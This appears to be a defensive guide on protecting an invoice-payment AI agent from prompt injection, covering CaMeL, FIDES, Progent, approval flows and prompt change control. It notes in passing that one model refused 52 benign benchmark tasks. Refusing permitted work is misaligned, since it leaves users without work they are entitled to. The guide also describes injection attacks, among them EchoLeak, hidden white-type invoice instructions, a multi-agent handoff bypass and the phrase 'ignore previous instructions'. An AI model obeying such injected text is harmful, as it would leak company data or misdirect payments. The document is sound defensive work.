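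Lists of forbidden phrases are a poor substitute for this marking and training. David C points out that an attacker can rephrase "ignore previous instructions" in endless ways, and advises companies to distrust any product advertised as stopping prompt injection completely.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 measures the effect of screening. In one test, an automated attacker developed by Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The test was deliberately harsh, because the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios. Screening reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded fell only from 38 to 36.

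Also checking the agent's tool calls can help more. Anthropic's auto mode screens incoming text and uses a classifier to block dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on, compared with 3.7% without it. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2.3% (by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials). In September's test of 110 browser scenarios, one attack got past auto mode on Claude Fable 5. The attacks in that test had been developed against an older model, so attackers working directly on the newer ones might do better.

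### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email and files. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw in it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email, Copilot could send internal data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. That data could include anything Copilot could retrieve for the employee, including emails, Teams chats and documents in OneDrive and SharePoint.

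Microsoft already used a classifier to screen incoming text for injections, but Aim's email got past it. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it said no customer had been affected. The repair closed this leak but left one model reading strangers' emails and confidential files together.

### How often attacks succeed now

Companies that publish success rates for prompt injection attacks do so in different forms. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the large developers' safety documents. Anthropic gave rates for four settings, some with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one setting, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3. Buyers therefore also need independent tests.

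Gray Swan builds its benchmark from public competitions, including one it ran with government institutes and several AI developers (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In that competition, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and found weaknesses in all of them (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). For the version in Anthropic's system card, Gray Swan selected 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models and replayed them in 37 scenarios.

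*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests agents against something closer to a determined attacker. It used 1,024 browser tasks and seven agents. Each attack started with a fixed text, which was then revised up to 64 times in response to what the agent did. The table shows these results beside those from the system card.

| Attack setting | Model | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 0.1% |
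| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 1.0% |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 4.8% |
| Gray Swan's fixed attacks | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 9.2% |
| Browser tasks, original text | Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 2.05% |
| Browser tasks, revised text | Claude Sonnet 5 | Up to 64 | 30.66% |
| Browser tasks, original text | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0.49% |
| Browser tasks, revised text | GPT-5.5 | Up to 64 | 65.23% |

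In *BrowseSafe++*, revised attacks succeeded against the other five agents on 79% to 95% of tasks. GPT-5.5 looked safer than Sonnet 5 against fixed attacks but much weaker against revised ones, so a ranking based on fixed attacks can mislead a buyer.

Revised attacks succeeded more often when they only had to alter the agent's answer than when they had to change something in an application. The rates were 40.57% and 7.90% for Sonnet 5, and 81.43% and 28.52% for GPT-5.5. The lower rates for application changes are mildly reassuring for an agent that moves money, but a wrong answer can also be expensive, for instance if the payables agent tells Maria that a fraudulent invoice matches its purchase order and she approves it.

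Results also vary with the kind of agent. In Gray Swan's benchmark, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were against agents that operated a computer through its screen, where 4.1% of attackers succeeded within 15 attempts. No attacker succeeded within 15 attempts against agents that called tools, as the payables agent does.

An attack success rate depends on the test as well as the model. In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% at 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September its rate was 4.8%, on a version with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. A low rate can also be an accident of how the test was run. *INFUSE* (2026) judged 19.6% of attacked runs across its models to be compromised. It reports only 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but warns that a spending cap had cut that model's runs short.

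The model that answers a request may not be the one the company chose. Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous topics sometimes pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the harsh coding test, this happened to about 64% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups of requests may have differed in difficulty, so this does not prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, but a company should ask which models might read its invoices.

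The newest independent figures come from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Both are open-weight models, which companies can run on their own servers. A company that does so to keep its invoices private should expect to add more protection.

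### One success among many attempts

Suppose one malicious document in a hundred succeeds, and the agent reads 500 of them. If each has the same chance *p* and the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is

```
P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993
```

or 99.3%. With a success rate of one in a thousand it would be 39%, and with one in ten thousand about 5%. Here *n* counts only malicious documents, so a company that receives few of them faces a much lower risk. But an attacker decides how many to send, and 500 emails cost next to nothing.

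Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and real results depart from it in both directions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in late 2025 a single attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time, compared with the 99% that the formula predicts. Attacks probably failed almost every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others, so further attempts in the harder scenarios added little. An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. For GPT-5.5 in *BrowseSafe++*, the formula predicts a 27% success rate after 64 attempts, but the actual rate was 65%.

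Reducing the attack success rate is worthwhile even if some attacks still succeed. A low rate prevents most attacks by people who send one standard text to thousands of companies, and it forces a more determined attacker to try repeatedly, which leaves traces. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the text and may be noticed while doing so. If one in a thousand independent attempts succeeds, an attacker needs to send about 693 emails for a 50% chance of at least one success, which gives the pump maker time to react if somebody is watching the mailbox.

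A low attack success rate doesn't reduce the loss when an attack succeeds. If the agent can change a supplier's account and then pay it €10,000, a thief with a one-in-a-thousand chance can expect to gain €10 per email, far more than an email costs to send. Halving the success rate halves that expected gain but not the €10,000 loss. David C advises against using a language model where a company could not tolerate the remaining risk. The pump maker can probably tolerate an occasional wrong amount, which the purchase order would reveal, but not payments to a thief's account.

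## Designing agents so that outside text cannot choose their actions

Marking, training and screening make an invoice less likely to mislead the model, but some still will. The pump maker can therefore build the agent so that a misled model cannot choose the agent's actions. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reviews a set of such designs. They make an agent safer but less useful by preventing it from solving arbitrary tasks.

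### A planner that never reads the invoice

In 2023 Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed splitting an agent between two models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools. Outside text goes only to the reader, which has no tools. The software stores the reader's answers under names such as `$amount`, and the planner can use a name in a tool call without seeing its value.

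The reader may follow the hidden instruction in the invoice's white type, but it has no tool for editing supplier records, and the planner never receives the instruction. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), an analysis with computer-checked proofs, confirms that an injection cannot add a tool call to an agent built this way.

An injection can still change the data in a call that the planner has already chosen. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the reader return a different address. The plan stays the same, but the document goes to the attacker. An invoice listing a thief's bank account would redirect a payment in the same way.

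### CaMeL on an invoice

In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues published CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind that closes this gap. The planner writes its whole plan as a short program before any software opens the email. For the pump maker, the program might look like this:

```
email   = read_invoice_email()
invoice = reader("Extract order number, amount, bank account", email)
order   = look_up_order(invoice.order_number)
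if invoice.amount <= order.amount:
    queue_payment(invoice.bank_account, invoice.amount)
```

CaMeL then handles an invoice as follows:

1. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email. It labels the text with its source and with the people who may read it.
2. The reader extracts the three values in a fixed format.
3. The interpreter gives each value the email's labels. Anything the program calculates from a labelled value gets the same labels.
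4. Before the program queues the payment, the interpreter applies the company's policy for that tool. The policy here forbids paying an account number that came from an email.
5. The interpreter refuses the payment or asks a person to decide.

Debenedetti and colleagues call the labels capabilities, a different use of the word from Hardy's. The interpreter is an enforcement point, so its decision does not depend on whether the reader detected anything suspicious.

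This program would fail on legitimate invoices too, because it always takes the account from the email. The planner should use the account on the supplier's record instead. Even then, a strict policy could block the payment, because the program used an order number from the email to find the record. The company has to set a policy that lets an email select a record but not supply the account. An attacker could then divert a payment only to another genuine supplier.

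The payment service already checks bank accounts against the supplier's record, which provides much the same protection as labels and is simpler. Labels are more useful when there is no list of correct values to check against. For example, they can stop the agent from emailing one supplier's prices to another, because the second supplier is not allowed to read them.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check before the program runs. It works out every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planner, which can write a new program. The check also catches a missing approval step before the agent starts work, rather than halfway through. One sample rule forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount came from an untrusted source. The pump maker could not use that rule unchanged, because its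 amounts come from invoices, which are untrusted.

### How many tasks CaMeL completes

The usual test is *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks involve simulated office work, banking, travel and Slack, a workplace chat service. Later researchers have rerun CaMeL on it with these results when no attack was present:

| Test | Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
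|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 66.3% | 43.1% |
| Multi-agent version | GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Multi-agent version | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Multi-agent version | GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| Multi-agent version | Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% |

The Qwen result comes from *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026). The others come from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), which divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents. The Fable 5 figures cover only 45 tasks because the model refused the other 52, even though they contained no attack.

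CaMeL reduces task completion much less with a better model. The drop was 40 percentage points with GPT-4.1 and 13 with GPT-5.5. However, Peters-Gill and colleagues set no security policies, so these figures measure only the effect of planning in advance. Refusals under a real policy would reduce completion further. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a worse result for an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed only 29 of 97 tasks.

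Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds a reference to a credit note in an invoice can look for the note, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its plan already allowed for that step. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add the formats to the tool descriptions.

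With CaMeL, the average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. In the *SecureClaw* test, none of the 629 attacks succeeded. These were fixed attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them even without CaMeL, so the benchmark is too easy to show how much the design adds for a strong model. The case for CaMeL rests more on its structure, which stops injected text from adding a tool call, however persuasive it is.

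### Passing instructions between agents

That protection can fail when one agent gives another a task. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The applicant database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both ignored this instruction, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan.

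All the attacks that still succeeded in the benchmark worked this way. The remedy splits each request into an instruction that the receiving planner reads and a set of values that it cannot access. The interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction. With this change no attack succeeded, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0% of the tasks, compared with 73.2% under ordinary CaMeL.

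### Labels for trust and secrecy

FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, lets the planner adapt as it goes. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) groups it with CaMeL as a version of Willison's design. Every piece of data in FIDES has two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted, and the confidentiality label records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label of each kind:

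```
untrusted combined with trusted = untrusted
{accounts, purchasing} ∩ {accounts, audit} = {accounts}
```

The second line means that only the accounts department may read a text that draws on both documents. Two policies cover most attacks. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to the call, and it may send information only if every recipient is allowed to read it.

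If an ordinary planner reads an email, everything it generates afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks it from making payments. FIDES therefore shows the planner only names that stand for untrusted results, as Willison proposed. The planner can ask the reader about a hidden text and restrict the answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a short list. An attacker can make the answer wrong but cannot fit a new instruction into it, so the company can let the planner see the answer and act on it.

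Even a short answer can do great harm. Zhou and Zhang's example is asking a source whether a confidential draft is approved for release, where a false "yes" would send the draft outside the company. Similarly, the pump maker should check its own delivery records to see whether the goods arrived, rather than ask the reader whether an invoice proves it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without an attack, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

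| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without a policy, and none succeeded once they enforced one. But they labelled a field untrusted if an attack in the benchmark used it. A company does not know where attacks will arrive, so it has to label more fields as untrusted or risk missing one.

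The banking result matters most for the pump maker. In 44% of the banking tasks, but only 5% of the office tasks, the right next step depended on the content of the data. Many of these banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. FIDES blocked these by design, because a genuine instruction in a file looks the same as an injected one. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the hidden values more skilfully and completed more tasks, but no model can complete a task that the policy forbids.

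### Rules on tool arguments

A company can also leave the agent unchanged and check every tool call against rules. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a rule specifies a tool and the values it may receive. A rule for the pump maker could allow payments of up to €10,000 to accounts on a list. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A model writes the initial rules from the user's request, before it sees any outside text, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that can compare logical conditions exactly, then checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. Progent requires approval if they would and otherwise applies them automatically. A deceived model can therefore propose broader rules but cannot put them into effect without approval.

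On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though Shi and colleagues automatically approved every change to its rules. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each proposal to broaden them, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of the changes needed approval. In the *SecureClaw* comparison, Progent completed 59 tasks to CaMeL's 29, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded against Progent.

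Progent's rules limit the values in a call but do not track where they came from. ToolFence does, and it classifies each argument in one of three ways:

- **Attested.** The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- **Derived.** The value must come from a particular field in the result of a particular tool.
- **Free.** The agent can choose the value, because nothing sensitive depends on it.

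Each permission also has a budget, such as one payment. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. Another message contains an instruction to pay Mallory the same amount. ToolFence blocks the payment call to Mallory because the recipient did not come from the bill, even though the tool and amount are correct.

This protects the user only if the bill is genuine. At the pump maker, the invoice itself may be fraudulent, so the rule has to take the recipient from the supplier's record. If the rule took the recipient from the invoice, ToolFence would enforce it just as strictly and let the payment go to the attacker.

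With Qwen3-max, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against ToolFence, which completed 64.3% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 66.3% for an undefended agent. In the part of the test that Li and colleagues timed, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. On AgentLAB, a benchmark in which attacks unfold over many steps, 29.4% of attacks succeeded against ToolFence, down from 76.3% without a defence. When a task needs a permission that the original rules lack, ToolFence uses a separate model to decide whether to grant it, and that model can make mistakes.

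All these results come from simulated mailboxes and bank accounts, so they are weak evidence of how often a real accounts department would have to deal with refusals. Shi and colleagues also connected Progent to LangChain, OpenAI's Agents SDK and the coding agent OpenHands, where about 1% of attacks succeeded. This shows that a company could add Progent to common software without rebuilding its agent, but these tests still used AgentDojo's simulated tasks.

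### Writing and maintaining the rules

People must write the rules and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's main limitations, and Willison, who quotes them, still finds such policies hard to work out after two decades in application security. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent, whose guarantees depend on rules that people can easily get wrong. It adds that Progent checks only tool calls, so an attacker can still change what the agent tells its user.

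Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement method assumed the rules were written by someone competent and honest. None dealt with mistakes in the rules. One of the papers tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from public code and found ways around 69.0% to 98.6% of them, depending on the type of bypass. Listing what an agent may do, as Progent does by default, is safer because an action missing from the list is refused rather than allowed.

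False refusals also cost money. If a supplier changes its name after a merger, the agent may refuse all its invoices until somebody updates the record. Staff who see many of these refusals will be tempted to loosen the rule for every supplier. The pump maker should record the reason for each refusal so that the rule's owner can correct the rule for that supplier alone.

For routine invoices, the pump maker does not need a planner. A developer can write the short program from the CaMeL example once, correct where it gets the bank account, and have a colleague review it. A model then acts only as the reader. The company loses little flexibility, because the steps are the same for nearly every invoice and the program can send exceptions to a clerk. It can keep a planner with read-only tools for unusual requests, such as Maria's question about why the company paid Harlow Seals twice.

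### What a deceived reader can still do

Suppose Harlow Seals delivers goods worth €4,800, and somebody sends an invoice in its name for €4,900. The amount is a valid number from the expected field, and the payment would go to the correct account, so no label or rule about origins can show that the amount is wrong. The program can catch the error by requiring the invoice to match the purchase order exactly. If the order gives only an estimate, a person has to check the amount. A deceived reader can also omit information, for example by reporting no late-payment charge when the invoice contains one.

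Outside text can also affect which part of a plan the agent carries out. If the plan is to pay urgent invoices today and others at the end of the month, anyone can get paid sooner by writing "urgent" in their email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL allows it because both outcomes were in the plan. The developer therefore has to make sure every branch is acceptable whatever the email says.

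Branches can also remove a label by accident. For example, a program might set `delivered = True` if the reader reports that the goods arrived. The value `True` comes from the program, so a system that only tracks copied data would treat it as trusted, even though it depends on the email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that such tracking is not enough for some plans. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that CaMeL's interpreter misses some such cases.

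Refusals can also leak information, because an attacker who sees the values in a refused call may see the confidential data that the policy was protecting. The pump maker's error messages to suppliers should therefore contain no details of the refused call. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* finds that showing only the name of the refused tool is harmless in its example.

### The Rule of Two

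A company may not have the time or staff to build any of this. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick check for a planned agent. In a single session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties unless a person or another reliable check supervises it:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change records or communicate with the outside world.

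The payables agent has all three. It reads strangers' invoices, sees purchase orders and contracts, and can queue payments and send emails. The pump maker could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | How | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | An employee checks each invoice before the agent sees it | The employee cannot see white type on a white page |
| Sensitive access | The agent only extracts data, and ordinary software does the matching | The agent cannot investigate discrepancies |
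| Outward action | The agent drafts payments, and a clerk releases them | Clerks have to review every payment |

Microsoft's payables agent takes the last approach, since it only creates drafts. Meta also allows an agent's capabilities to change during a session. For example, an agent could search the web and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

The rule is easy to apply because it ignores detail. It treats an agent that can send a fixed acknowledgement the same as one that can move €10,000. Meta warns that the rule does not cover ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions, and that a design that follows the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it.

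### Which actions a person should approve

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests looking for the most consequential result an agent can produce before somebody else has to make a decision. If that result is irreversible, expensive or hard to detect, the company should require approval before it. The amount of money alone is a poor guide. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and price may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal is a new contract that nobody asked the agent to sign.

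For the pump maker, a reasonable division would be:

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Pay an invoice that matches its order and delivery, to the account on file | The agent, within its limits |
| Pay more than the order, or pay without a delivery record | An accounts clerk |
| Pay a new supplier or a recently changed account | A clerk, after phoning a number already on file |
| Renew a contract or subscription | The manager who holds the budget |
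| Send a standard acknowledgement to a known address | The agent |
| Send prices or documents, or write to a new address | A clerk, after reading the message |

Approval protects only the action it precedes. OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message does not undo the agent's earlier reading of sensitive records, which could leak through another tool. Everything that depends on the approval must also wait for it, but Khan found that some agent frameworks fail to ensure this.

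### What the approver must see

An approver who sees only the model's summary may be reading the attacker's words. A request such as "Pay the usual Harlow Seals invoice?" gives Maria nothing to check. The software should show her details taken from the tool call and the company's own records. Here, she would see a €4,900 payment to an account on file since 2019, an order for €4,800 and a record of complete delivery. The software should also mark any value that came from an email and highlight anything that differs from the last payment.

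Maria may be answering whether a piece of data, such as a new account number, is correct, or whether the company should act on it. Zhou and Zhang describe a planning system, Prudentia, that separates these questions. At the pump maker, confirming a supplier's new account should not also release the pending €9,000 payment to it.

A person's approval of a payment should cover only the values shown on the screen, and the software should ask again if the amount or account changes. Zhou and Zhang also recommend recording the exact version the person approved, so that later checks enforce the same limits. If nobody answers, the payment should wait.

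### Approval fatigue

People who receive many permission requests stop examining them. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Willison adds that this can happen even to careful people, and mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. One study in Rashidi's review examined 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks and found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly approving its actions. Many people will choose unrestricted access to avoid the constant approvals.

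A rough calculation shows why it matters which actions need approval. Suppose the pump maker receives 90 invoices a day, or 5,400 in a quarter with 60 working days, and one of them is fraudulent. If Maria has 90 minutes a day for approvals and every invoice needs one, she can spend one minute on each, and she will approve 5,399 genuine invoices for the one fraudulent invoice she sees. If the software sends her only four exceptions a day, she sees 240 in a quarter and can spend more than 20 minutes on each, which is enough time to phone the supplier.

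The shorter list doesn't help with fraud that the company's rules miss. For example, a false invoice that matches a real order and delivery would go through without Maria seeing it. The company can catch some of these frauds by also sending her a few ordinary invoices at random. It can check her attention by occasionally including a harmless test invoice with a wrong account number. If she approves it, the company should first consider whether she is getting too many requests.

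Progent's figures look encouraging, since only 6% of rule changes needed approval and human review stopped every attack. But 6% can still mean many approvals when there are many rule changes, and a person reviewing a security benchmark is probably more alert than a clerk at the end of the month. For payments, the pump maker should therefore keep the fixed limits and the account check in place even after Maria approves, so that one careless click cannot send money to an unverified account.

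## Putting system prompts under change control

Fixed limits and approvals restrict what the payables agent can do, but its system prompt shapes most of its decisions within those limits. Editing the prompt therefore changes a production system just as editing its code does. The agent uses the new prompt on its next run and may pay different invoices. Prompt edits are easier to overlook than code edits because anyone with access to the prompt field can make them, and a bad edit usually causes no error message.

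### One changed phrase

Suppose the pump maker's system prompt has a rule about overcharges. An engineer thinks "total" is unclear because some suppliers take deposits, and rewrites the line:

```
- Hold any invoice whose total is higher than its purchase order.
+ Hold any invoice whose amount due is higher than its purchase order.
```

Harlow Seals then sends the final invoice for an order of €4,800. The invoice charges €5,200, subtracts a €1,000 deposit the pump maker has already paid, and leaves €4,200 due. Under the old rule, the agent would have held the invoice because €5,200 is more than €4,800. Under the new rule, the agent pays it, and the company loses €400.

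The edit also causes the opposite error. Another supplier charges €3,000, as ordered, and adds a reminder of €500 still unpaid from last month. The amount due is €3,500, so the agent holds an invoice it would have paid before the edit. A second engineer would probably approve the edit as a clarification, but a clerk who handles deposits every day might spot the problem.

### What small edits did in tests

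Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested the kind of general advice that people add to prompts in the hope of improving them. The tests used two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with 30 cases for each task. One task was to extract data from texts such as invoices in a strict format. Another was to answer questions from supplied documents and cite them. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed every check:

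| Task and model | Original prompt | Generic rules added to the request | Improved system prompt | Advice written not to conflict with the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Cited answers, Llama | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Cited answers, Qwen | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |

The improved system prompt nearly solved the extraction task but made both models worse at cited answers. The generic rules slightly raised Llama's score on cited answers but cut Qwen's from 26 to 9. Even advice written to avoid conflicts lowered both models' scores on that task. Scores on a third task, following format instructions, varied less, between 17 and 24.

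These results do not predict how a current large model would respond. Commey wrote the prompts, the tests and the checks, generated many of the cases from templates, and ran each case once. The original extraction prompt was also weak, since the models often wrapped correct data in extra text that the strict format did not allow. But the results do show that a prompt edit can help one task and harm another, so a company has to test both. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that small changes to a system prompt can improve tool-calling scores at least as much as further training does.

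Editing one part of a prompt can also affect behaviour governed by another part. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) tested an agent that scores how well a candidate's CV matches a job. Adding one irrelevant entry to a shared rules file raised the average score by 0.17 on a scale from 1 to 5. Neither adding an unrelated 200-line module nor changing the format had a detectable effect. No recommendation changed in any of the 144 runs, which covered only 12 job descriptions and one model, so this is weak evidence of practical harm. The shift would matter more if the agent's scores were used in a ranking.

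### What belongs in a release

System prompts consist mostly of operating instructions. Patsakis and colleagues assigned about 58% of the words in their 407 prompts to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety. These shares are approximate, because their classifier was right for only 35 of 48 sampled passages. System prompts also change often. In the Claude prompts that Anthropic publishes, each new release added and removed an average of about 1,300 words for Sonnet models and 1,400 for Opus models.

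A release should also record the agent's skills, retrieval settings, stored memory and software settings, because these affect its behaviour too. Many parts of a release can change without passing through ordinary code review:

| Part | Example at the pump maker | How it can change without code review |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The rule on overcharges | Somebody edits it in an admin page or database |
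| Tool definitions | The description of the payment tool | The tool server returns a new description |
| Reusable skills | Written steps for handling credit notes | An outside author publishes an update |
| Retrieval settings | Which policy documents the agent searches | Somebody replaces a file in a shared folder |
| Stored memory | A note that a supplier usually bills in two parts | The agent writes it during a run |
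| Permissions | The €10,000 payment cap | An administrator changes it in the directory |
| Agent software and its settings | How much of a long conversation the agent keeps | A vendor's update installs automatically |

Stored memory is the hardest part to record because it changes as the agent works. The release can instead specify what the agent may write there, and the company can save a dated copy of the memory before each update.

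*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such parts matter by testing ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, one for professional office work and one for work across several applications. Each test removed, padded or falsified one input: the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the tool definitions. Scores fell by an average of 21.8% on the office benchmark and 26.4% on the other. These changes were designed to disrupt the agent, so routine maintenance should do less damage.

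The most useful finding for reviewers is that rewriting a tool's description reduced one model's success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. A tool with a false description still runs without an error, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool.

A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skills are hard to review because there are so many. Lin and Liu describe OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 10,000 community-written skills, which can be paired in some 50 million ways, too many for anyone to test. The pump maker should copy the few skills it needs into its own repository and turn off automatic updates. Zhou and Zhang describe a further safeguard, SkillGuard, which checks that a running skill uses only the capabilities its manifest lists and the session allows.

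Configuration files can be risky even before the model reads them. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) discloses a flaw in the software behind its Amazon Q coding assistant. If a developer opened a malicious project and chose to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically.

### From an edit to a running release

The pump maker's agent currently runs release 14. The change to the overcharge rule would reach production as follows:

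1. An engineer edits the prompt in a version-controlled repository, which keeps every earlier version. Nobody can edit the live copy directly.
2. The engineer submits the change under their own name and explains which invoices it should affect.
3. A second person approves it. For a rule about payments, this should be someone from accounts payable.
4. An automated system runs the tests on the complete release.
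5. A build service packages release 15 and signs it.
6. The agent's software checks the signature and contents when it starts.
7. The new release handles a small share of invoices, then gradually the rest.
8. If something goes wrong, the company returns to release 14.

The explanation in step 2 takes a minute to write, but developers often leave it out. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (2026) cites earlier research that found commit messages often omit changes to prompts. Without the explanation, an investigator can see that the wording changed but not why.

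Steps 5 and 6 rely on hashes. A hash function converts a file into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. The build service lists the fingerprints in a manifest:

```
release:             15
system prompt:       9f2c41...
tool definitions:    41ab07...
skills:              c80e5d...
retrieval settings:  7712fa...
permissions:         e03b96...
```

It then signs the manifest with a private key that no one else holds. At start-up, the agent's software verifies the signature, recalculates each fingerprint and does not run if any of them differs. Someone who alters the prompt could also change its fingerprint in the manifest, but couldn't produce a valid signature for the altered manifest.

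### Reviews that people can bypass

In May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with messages about "white genocide" in South Africa. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces xAI's statement that someone made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Whoever made it bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes.

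The second review failed because xAI's systems let a person skip it and change the live prompt. xAI had some warning that this could happen. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, a co-founder had blamed an employee for another unapproved prompt change in February. After the May incident, xAI reversed the change and promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

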